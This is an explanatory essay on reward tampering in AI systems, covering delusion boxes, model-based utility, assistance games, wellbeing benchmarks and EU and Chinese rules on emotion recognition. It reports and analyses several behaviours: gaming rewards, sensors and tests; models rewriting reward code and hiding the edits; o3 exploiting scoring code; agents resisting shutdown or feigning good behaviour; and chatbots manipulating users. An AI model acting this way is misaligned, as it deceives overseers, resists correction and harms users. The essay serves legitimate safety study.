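Altering people is one form of reward tampering, which means raising the reward by changing the measurement, or the people measured, without bringing about the intended result. The assistant could also feed its sensors false input, for example by playing recorded laughter into its microphone, or edit the recogniser so that it always reports the top score.

If "perfect" covers the camera and microphone as well as the program, the assistant can't deceive the detector's sensors. It could still replace the detector with a worse one. The detector also wouldn't protect the owner from an assistant that altered their happiness, because it would report the altered happiness correctly.

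### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied what agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent writes a program d for the box, which turns the world's real output oᵉ into the observation o that the agent receives:

o = d(oᵉ)

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 every time. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box brings at least P per step. Not using it brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

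P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

If helping its owner earns 0.7, the household assistant will switch to the box by the time it is 77% sure that the box is real.

Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. A goal-seeking agent would use the box to feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and a prediction-seeking agent would use it to make its observations predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the world outside. This result offers little help to designers who want a machine to care about people.

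Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent shut up with its own delusions would be harmless. They supposed that the world could also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent then behaved exactly like one whose only aim was to preserve its code, because only a change to that code could interrupt its perfect reward. An owner who wanted to repair such a robot would be a threat to it. Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs, and the agents are idealised, but the reasoning is fairly simple and hard to fault for an agent that really does maximise its future reward.

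The box models an agent whose sensors are deceived. It also fits the case where the recogniser is changed fairly well, because the agent receives a false happiness score either way. It doesn't cover the case where people are changed so that a high score is accurate, which also earns the agent its reward.

### Judging the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed that an agent should value the state of the world as it understands it, rather than the signals it receives. He used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was glad that they seemed content. A film of happy dogs would not have satisfied him, because he would have known it was a film.

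Such an agent works in two steps. It learns a model of the world from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates a utility, a number for how good things are, from what the model implies:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the parts of the world that the agent can't see directly. The agent multiplies the utility of each possibility by its probability and adds up the results. If the household assistant assigns an 80% chance to its owner being content in the next room (utility 1) and a 20% chance to the owner being miserable (utility 0), the utility of h is 0.8. Holding a photograph of a smile in front of the camera wouldn't change that figure, because the assistant's probabilities would take into account where the smile came from.

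Hibbard tested the idea on a small artificial world. The agent earned utility by matching a hidden switch, which it could work out from two visible switches. The switches followed a regular pattern, except that one of them broke it 1% of the time. The agent could also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proved that it would not, because it would lose track of the pattern and its guesses about the hidden switch would get worse. This result depends on the world being unpredictable, since an agent that had learned the pattern of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by overwriting its observations.

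The paper supports its claim with two examples rather than a general proof. The designers also have to describe what they care about before the agent has a model, and hope that the description matches something in the model. The model can also be wrong. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

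Model-based utility handles deceived sensors well. It also gives some protection against a changed recogniser, because the agent uses its current utility function to judge any change to that function. An assistant that values its owner's happiness would expect to neglect the owner after such a change, so it would have a reason to refuse. Hibbard proved this under assumptions that include unlimited computing power. But if the utility function rewards the owner's happiness, an accurate model will predict that drugging the owner achieves it.

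### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016) pointed out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to write a utility function for a goal as vague as making people happy. Their agent instead assumes that there is a fixed but unknown true utility function, and learns it by treating each reward as evidence.

An agent that treats reward as evidence of what is good can still cheat by producing whatever evidence makes its job easiest. Suppose a chess program assigns a two-thirds chance to losing being bad, worth −1, and a one-third chance to losing being good, worth 1. Not losing is worth 0 either way. The program could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would treat that reward as proof that losing was good all along, so it expects this plan to be worth 1, compared with 0 for not losing.

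Everitt and Hutter's solution is to compare two predictions before each action. One, B, is the agent's estimate of the reward it will actually receive in the resulting state s. The other, C, is its estimate of the reward an honest signal would give there, based on its current beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every possible reward r:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

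Rigging the sensor fails the test because the program assigns a probability of 1 to receiving a reward of 1, but only ⅓ to an honest reward of 1. Losing without rigging the sensor passes, but its value is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program tries not to lose. The program can still learn from what happens after it acts. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking for milk, where deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

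They proved that, under this rule, the agent gains nothing by rigging its reward. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose the delusion with the highest reward, while under most settings the new agent's rule permitted only honest signals. But the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas an assistant acts for years. The proof also requires B and C to agree whenever the signal is honest, and how to ensure that in a realistic system was an open question.

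The method treats anything that can make the reward received differ from the true utility as a possible delusion, so it covers both sensors and recognisers. Whether it protects people depends on what the true utility function represents. If that is the owner's original judgement, drugging the owner into approval corrupts the evidence, and the method should forbid it. But if it is only how the owner feels, the drug really does increase utility and the reward is accurate.

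### Letting people's present values judge the future

Hibbard's final design deals with altered people directly, by changing whose opinion counts. His earlier machine would have scored each possible future by how satisfied people would be in that future. The new one scores it by what people as they are now would think of it:

earlier: score = average of V(person then, future)
final: score = average of V(person now, future)

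Here V is a value between 0 and 1. The machine gains nothing by changing what people will want later, because those later wants no longer affect the score. Suppose the household assistant's owner would rate a future of drugged delight at 0.1 if shown it. With γ at 0.95, altering the owner is then worth about 1.5 instead of 15.5, and helping is still worth 14.

Hibbard's design has two stages. First, a system that cannot act learns a detailed model of everyone by watching people talk with separate assistants, each of which knows only one person. A second system then uses the model to choose actions. For each future it considers, a simulated copy of each person now alive explores a simulation of that future and rates it. Hibbard preferred this to written rules because people describe their own values badly. In one experiment he cites, men chose which of two photographs they found more attractive,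 and when researchers secretly handed them the other one, many explained why they had preferred it.

He kept versions of his old safeguards for the badly off and the dead. He also added one that fixes the list of people when the machine evaluates its options, so that it has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

Fixing people's values permanently would cause a different problem. Hibbard asked whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and decided that the machine should relearn people's values regularly. This is sensible, but it weakens the protection that fixed values provide. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent whose utility function changes at each step has a reason to prevent the change, because it would later pursue different goals. An assistant serving its owner's present values might therefore try to stop the owner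 from changing those values.

People's present judgement can also be poor. Someone deep in grief might give a low rating to every future, including one in which they recover. Because the machine would search an enormous number of futures, it might find some that look wonderful on a simulated tour but are not. Hibbard admitted that the calculation could never be done exactly and called the design "collectivist and intrusive".

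It is still the most convincing of his proposals, because it gives up happiness as the goal and so blocks the plan he overlooked in 2001. The simulated people may judge a future by its freedom, its fairness or what happens to their children, so a future full of happy people could score badly.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

All these designs assume that the agent will tamper with its reward if it can. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defended that assumption in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. A perfect happiness detector would be such a box.

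The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever number the camera sees. Everything in its experience fits both explanations. It could test them by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward is then 1, the reward depends on what the camera sees, and the agent's best plan is to control the camera and keep everyone else away from it. Making the box more accurate would not change this reasoning.

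The paper lists the assumptions its argument depends on. The agent must be able to think of both explanations, must have no strong built-in preference for the one its designers intended, and must judge that the test is worth making and would sacrifice little. It must also have some way to secure its reward and be able to outwit people who try to stop it. Designers can try to make some of these assumptions false. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Badri Vellambi, describes an agent that seeks only the reward within a short episode and shares a sealed room with its operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent has little to gain from influencing the world outside.

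Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to the starting point in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In his view, reward is a tool for changing an agent and need not become what the agent wants. A common form of training adjusts the network's settings θ by

change in θ = η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where η sets the size of the step, A is how much better than expected the action a turned out, and the last term is the direction that makes a more likely in situation s. Only actions that the agent has actually taken enter the formula. If the household assistant never edits its recogniser during training, it gets no encouragement to do so, however large the reward would have been. It may come to value cooking well, or the owner's company, without any interest in the number.

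Byrnes took a similar view in the comments on one of his 2025 posts. He argued that an agent rewarded when someone presses a red button will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and join the wires behind the button, although it would be hooked if it ever did. Many people likewise avoid an addictive drug because they know it would feel good. A commenter replied that this seems fragile, because a slightly cleverer agent would trace the wires from the button to its own reward. Byrnes answered that he understands how drugs work and still doesn't want them.

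Turner's reply is persuasive for agents that learn habits from experience, while Cohen and colleagues' argument is more persuasive for agents that predict their reward and plan to get it. Future systems may do some of each. This dispute matters less to the happiness proposal than it may seem, because an assistant that simply wanted its owner to be happy, and had no interest in its reward, would still have a reason to drug the owner's coffee.

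There is good evidence that current language models sometimes tamper with how people score them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then small deceptions. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote it in 100,000 attempts. The researchers had built the training tasks to encourage this behaviour.

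Cheating has been much more common where a model can see how its score is calculated. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could usually see the scoring code, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set. Once, when asked to make a program faster, it found the correct answer already computed by the scoring system and returned that. These results show that models will exploit a weak measurement, but not that they care about reward for its own sake, since a habit of passing tests by any available means would look the same. o3 also didn't raise its score by changing people. The closest evidence of that is Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to talk simulated users out of booking.

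### Silver and Sutton's answer

Silver and Sutton think that learning from experience could make these problems easier to correct. Their agents would live in one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations. For a fitness goal, a reward grounded in measured effects might be

r = w₁ × heart rate score + w₂ × sleep score + w₃ × steps score

The agent acts to raise r, while a second level of learning uses the user's feedback to change the weights. If the user says they are exhausted, w₃ might fall and w₂ might rise.

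They argue that such an agent could notice when it was causing concern or distress and change course. Their example is Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole Earth. Signs of human concern would change the machine's reward long before that. In a podcast, Silver described a system that, like Hibbard's, would understand people's "distress signals and their happiness signals". The essay adds that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any runaway improvement. It also acknowledges that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods, and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

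In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) expects the plan to fail. A powerful agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise forever under threat of death, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. Changing how much each measure counts would not help, he argues, if every possible combination is dangerous.

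Byrnes accepts that developers can correct mistakes as they appear today by switching the agent off, changing its reward and trying again, and that this works well. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle, and may behave perfectly until nobody can stop it. Making its rewards short-term would reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes doesn't think kindness in current chatbots is usually a pretence, because they learned most of their behaviour from human writing. He doesn't expect an agent trained almost entirely by reward to learn kindness this way, though he thinks some safe reward function probably exists.

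Byrnes probably overstates the case against moderately capable agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that people can keep gaining if they revise a reward as their needs change, and Silver and Sutton's second level is a way to do that. The disagreement is mainly about how long people will be able to correct the reward, and Silver and Sutton don't say what happens when an agent can prevent corrections.

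Their plan also repeats the mistake Hibbard found in his own. It uses the user's satisfaction to correct the reward, but the agent has been influencing that user for months or years before it asks. If the agent had made the user easy to please, the user would sincerely report that nothing needed to change.

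## How else can emotion signals be used, and what does the law allow?

Emotion signals can help a machine even when they are not its reward. A smile can be weak evidence about what a person wants, and a distressed message can be a reason to ask whether someone is all right. Surveys and written standards can serve much of the purpose for which Hibbard proposed using faces. European Union (EU) law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, and allows most other uses under conditions. China's newest rules specify how companion chatbot providers should respond when users are in distress or becoming dependent.

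### What one smile is worth

Suppose the household assistant wants to know whether an evening went well by its owner's own standards, and starts at 50%. The owner smiles during 60% of good evenings and 50% of bad ones, because smiling is partly a habit. If the owner smiles, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | smile) = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

An evening without a smile lowers the probability to 44%. The assistant's estimate should therefore barely change whether or not it sees a smile, whereas a robot rewarded for smiles would get a full point for one.

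The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two smile rates, which is only 1.2 here. Words can be much more informative. If the owner says "I wish I'd rung my sister instead" after 5% of good evenings and 40% of bad ones, that remark lowers the probability that the evening was good from 50% to 11%.

Flattery shows why it matters whether an assistant treats a smile as evidence or as a reward. Suppose the owner smiles 90% of the time after a compliment, whether the evening is good or bad. An assistant that knows this learns nothing from the smile, so its estimate that the evening is good stays at 50%. It has no reason to flatter the owner just to get a smile, but an assistant rewarded for smiles would have a strong reason to.

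Repeated smiles can mislead the assistant if it treats each one as new information. Ten independent smiles would raise its estimate to 86%. But if the owner smiles out of politeness, the same habit explains all ten, and the assistant should be much less confident.

### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot keeps a probability for each possible version of the reward and updates it by watching the person. The robot has a reason to ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach it.

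In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), they showed why such a robot may let people stop it. Suppose the owner has left a letter to the estranged sister on the table. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner wants it posted, which would be worth 2, and a 30% chance that the owner doesn't, which would make posting it worth −4. Its options are

post it: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2
leave it: 0
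ask, and post it only if the owner agrees: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

Asking is best because the owner's answer prevents the bad outcome. Asking is worth less if the owner sometimes answers wrongly. It is worth 0.88 if 80% of answers are right, but only 0.1 if the owner answers at random, in which case the assistant should post the letter without asking. Whether a robot defers to people therefore depends on how reliable it estimates their judgement to be.

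### Treating the reward function as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues, applies the same reasoning to the reward that designers write. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what they wanted in those situations:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

Here w is the true reward, w̃ is the reward the designers wrote, M is the environment they had in mind, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In the paper's main example, the designers of a robot that crosses grass and dirt never think about lava. When the robot later finds lava, it infers that the written reward gives no information about lava, and goes around it.

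The household assistant's designers might have rewarded smiles while thinking of homes where a robot could cook, talk and play music. That reward would make equal sense whether they wanted smiles by any means or wanted the owner to have a good life. The assistant can't determine which they meant from the written reward, and the difference becomes important once it can open the medicine cabinet and could drug the owner to produce smiles.

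Uncertainty alone would not keep the owner safe. Suppose the assistant thinks the two goals are equally likely, and secretly drugging the owner would be worth 3 under one and −1 under the other. The average is 1, so an assistant that goes by the average would go ahead. The robot in the paper instead judges a plan by the worst plausible version of the reward. Drugging the owner then scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing. But such an assistant may also refuse harmless new things, such as an unfamiliar recipe.

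### Where these designs fall short

An assistant can learn what people want from their behaviour only if it has a reasonable account of how the two are related. An owner who pours another glass of wine every night may want the wine, or may want to stop and keep failing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which one is right, so designers have to add assumptions about which actions are mistakes.

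The assistant also becomes less uncertain as it learns, so it has less reason to ask questions or accept correction. That is fine if it has learned the right thing, but in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey gave examples in which a robot with a mistaken model of people ignores an instruction to shut down. Yudkowsky similarly objects that a machine that has learned all it can from its programmers will no longer have a reason to defer to them.

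Most assistance games also assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found that existing methods may reward an AI system for changing what people want. Hibbard found the same flaw in his own proposal. Treating smiles as evidence helps against faked smiles, but designers still have to decide whether to count the owner's wishes from before or after the assistant influenced them.

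Until recently, researchers could solve these games only in very small worlds. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. The result shows that a program can be useful while it is still uncertain about a very large set of goals, though the goal of a building task is much easier to check than what someone wants from life.

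### Asking later, and asking better

Designers could replace the camera with a survey, for example by asking the owner every month how life is going. A monthly answer is more likely than a smile at dinner to reflect a missed bill or a neglected friend. But it comes too late to show which of the assistant's thousands of actions made the difference, and people who gave up on the assistant may not reply.

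Surveys also need many people. Suppose that answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, and a better assistant would raise them by 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 1,570 people

A company with a million users can run that test easily but a robot in one home can't, so monthly surveys are better for choosing between two versions of a product than for training a single assistant.

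What people are asked matters as well as when they are asked. Asking people what they would like to want can give different answers from watching what they choose. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues tested this in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (2023), an experiment with 6,488 people. Recommendations based on people's ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks than those based on their actual preferences, but the people who received them felt better off, thought their time better spent and were more willing to use the service again. People again gave these answers soon afterwards, so the results don't show that anyone's life improved.

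Written standards are another option. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of principles, and another model learns from its judgements. People can read and dispute the principles, which they can't do with a recogniser's settings. The judging model can still misapply them, as when models accepted a lone colon as a solution.

Several measures are harder to satisfy than one, especially if a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose an assistant scores 90 for mood and 10 for health. The ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and it falls to 0 if either score does. Combining measures doesn't help with anything they all leave out.

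### Scoring chatbots on wellbeing

Several recent tests apply written standards to chatbots. Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues' *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, health, money and faith, and combines the scores with a geometric mean. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. Including faith as a separate area is debatable because it lowers the score of a model that an atheist might find perfectly helpful.

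HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, gives models 800 realistic scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Three language models score the answers on principles such as respecting users' attention. People first scored some answers by hand to check these judges. Every model scored higher when told to prioritise wellbeing, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it, which shows how easily a company could undo good behaviour.

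The best validated of these tests, VERA-MH from the mental health company Spring Health, is narrower. It tests a chatbot in conversations with simulated users at different levels of suicide risk. In a 2026 study by Kate Bentley and colleagues, clinicians independently rated the conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI model that scores the conversations agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

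A model can therefore apply a clinical checklist about as consistently as clinicians do, but this doesn't show that people fare better with a high-scoring chatbot than with a low-scoring one. To find out, researchers would have to assign users to each and follow them for weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking chatbots. Without such a trial, these tests are most useful for catching clearly bad answers.

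### What happened when feeds used stated preferences

Social media companies have experience replacing signals of immediate reaction, though their feeds still mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological one for 806 users in early 2023. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

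The researchers then reordered the tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. The reordered feed contained less anger and hostility towards the other side, but partly because it showed fewer tweets from that side. Nobody used the reordered feed, so its longer-term effects are unknown.

The best summary of evidence from live feeds is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Tom Cunningham and colleagues drew on public results and a workshop with people who had worked on ranking at large platforms. They found that ranking by engagement is effective at keeping users, but that adding quality measures and surveys about individual posts can keep even more of them. Changes in ranking could also alter how often people reported bad experiences such as harassment, but they seldom changed wellbeing or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment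 to detect.

Companies may therefore have a commercial incentive to use stated preferences, but the field experiments give little reason to expect large gains in wellbeing. This may be because feeds have little effect on most people's lives. A household assistant that cooks, talks and handles the post would influence its owner much more, so its designers shouldn't assume their choice of measure matters as little.

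### Distress alarms

Detecting distress is the strongest practical case for using emotion signals. The system only needs to detect that something may be badly wrong, not measure how happy someone is, and it can start by just asking a question. Words are usually a better signal than a watch's readings, because people in danger often say so.

The main difficulty is that most people are not in distress at any given time. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 users are, and a detector is right 90% of the time about both groups:

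| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, or about 15.5%, are true. The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of distress nearly eightfold. But a company that telephoned a relative after every alarm would make more than five mistaken calls for every correct one.

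A second check makes alarms much more reliable. If another test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, 162 true alarms and 98 false ones remain after both tests, so 62% are true. However, requiring both tests to agree misses 38 people in distress instead of 20. Asking the person is often the best second check, and the response can become stronger as the evidence does. Even when only 15.5% of alarms are true, a gentle question is worthwhile if missing someone in distress is at least 5.5 times as bad as asking someone who is fine.

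Serious crises are rarer still. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, only about 1.3% of the same 90% detector's alarms would be true. For half its alarms to be true, the detector could falsely flag no more than about 0.14% of other users. Errors that small also affect the 0.15% estimate, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are difficult to measure.

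OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to train its models to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to help. It reported that inadequate answers fell by 65% to 80%. Clinicians judging the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, trained staff review signs of acute distress and may alert the parent.

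Anthropic described a similar system in *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (2025). A small model scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and if it finds any, a banner offers helplines and other support. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Risk that emerges gradually is evidently harder to handle than risk stated explicitly.

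An emotion signal works best as an alarm if developers don't also use it as a reward. A model trained to reduce the number of alarms might comfort people, but it might also learn to change the subject before they say anything that would trigger one.

### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. *Recital 18*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists happiness, satisfaction and amusement among its examples of emotions. Pain and fatigue don't count, so a system that detects fatigue in pilots falls outside the definition.

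The Commission's guidelines separate facial expressions from the emotions inferred from them, as Ekman and Friesen's coding system does. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, identifying a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The Beijing office doors that open for a smile might therefore fall outside the definition, as long as no program infers anyone's mood. The household assistant's recogniser would fall within it because its purpose is to estimate happiness.

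EU law is stricter about inferring emotions from faces and voices than from text, even though words are often the better guide to how someone feels. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text among the practices outside the ban. A company could train a chatbot on the moods it infers from users' messages without falling under these rules on emotion recognition, although training on the same users' voices could fall under them.

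### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It makes an exception for systems "intended for medical or safety reasons", as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasizes that the ban applies only if every condition is met, including those on purpose and setting.

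Whether the ban applies can depend on the setting. A call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, according to CMS, but not those of its staff. An online language course may also use emotion detection, but the robot tutor that read preschool children's faces would probably be illegal in an EU preschool today. The household assistant could fall under the ban if its camera also judged the mood of a paid carer, because the home is the carer's workplace.

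*Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, gives the reasons for the ban. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and within one person. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues also tested facial expressions for reliability and specificity. The recital adds that employers and schools have power over the people they observe, so a wrong reading could lead to unfair treatment.

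The scientific argument also applies in a shop or a living room, where the same recogniser would make the same mistakes. The imbalance of power therefore best justifies banning it only at work and in education. Better accuracy would address only part of the objection, since an employee may have good reason to keep even a correctly identified mood private.

### Duties outside work and education

Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and quality management, among other things. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

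*Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires an organisation that uses emotion recognition to inform people by the time they are first exposed to it, with an exception for some criminal investigations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers later analysis of recordings as well as live use, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

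This notice doesn't have to state the system's purpose, so a user could learn from it that a product reads emotions but not that the product is trained to raise the score. However, EU data protection law has its own rules about explaining why a company collects personal data. Someone who uses a robot at home for private purposes has no duty under Article 50(3) to inform guests, because the Act excludes personal use.

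In a consultation that drew 547 responses, several respondents asked the EU to extend its ban on emotion recognition to sensitive settings such as migration. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission saw no immediate need to do so, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk duties were insufficient. That is a weak reason, because those duties had not begun to apply, so nobody could yet have observed whether they worked. The Commission did mark the question for further consideration.

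According to the same report, most companion and therapy chatbots are not high-risk under the current list, but those with emotion recognition may be. A chatbot that listens for distress in a user's voice could therefore face heavier duties than one that ignores it. The extra scrutiny is reasonable for a sensitive technology, but it could discourage some developers from adding a useful alarm. Text-based alarms largely avoid the problem. The most harmful chatbots may also break the Act's separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

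### China's rules on companion chatbots

China's interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are based on the relationship between the user and the machine, whatever signals the machine reads. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they involve no such interaction. A household assistant that only cooked would probably be exempt too, but one that kept its owner company might not be.

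China's rules on AI companion bots require providers to identify safety risks to users while protecting their privacy, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation. If providers discover extreme emotional swings, they must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, providers must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final text is less direct about monitoring feelings than state media coverage. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that platforms must "detect emotional distress".

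The draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) went further, proposing that providers assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and that a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. Neither requirement is in the final measures. Providers will still need some form of detection, because official safety assessments cover how they identify users in extreme states, and the measures require them to be able to warn of excessive dependence. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that turning the draft into working compliance measures would be extremely difficult.

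The change is sensible because, given the base rates, a duty to assess everyone's emotions would produce many false alarms. It would also create a large store of private information. A duty to hand conversations to staff would require enough staff to answer the false alarms too. Contacting a relative is a serious step, and the final text reserves it for clear danger or major loss. A provider that followed the rules carefully would therefore need more than one uncertain reading of someone's mood before contacting one.

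The rules on dependence come closest to regulating what a system optimises. The goals of a service may not include replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or encouraging addiction. Providers also may not indulge users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. The second rule is more useful because it also covers side effects. A company that rewarded its system for making users smile could truthfully say that addiction was never its goal, even if some users became addicted.

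If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must display a reminder that the content comes from AI. It must also give every user a time reminder after each two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The maximum fine under the measures themselves is only 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), but regulators can also order a service to stop.

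In the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures define vulnerable users too narrowly and should also consider users' mental condition. This would protect some adults whom age-based rules miss, but it would also require providers to judge who is mentally unwell, which is even more sensitive than judging whether someone is upset.

The measures also limit what providers can train on. The draft would have required a user's separate consent before a provider trained a model on any of the user's interaction data. The final version requires it only for sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. A medical history would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a cheerful reply to a compliment would, and a company would need such replies to train a chatbot to please people.
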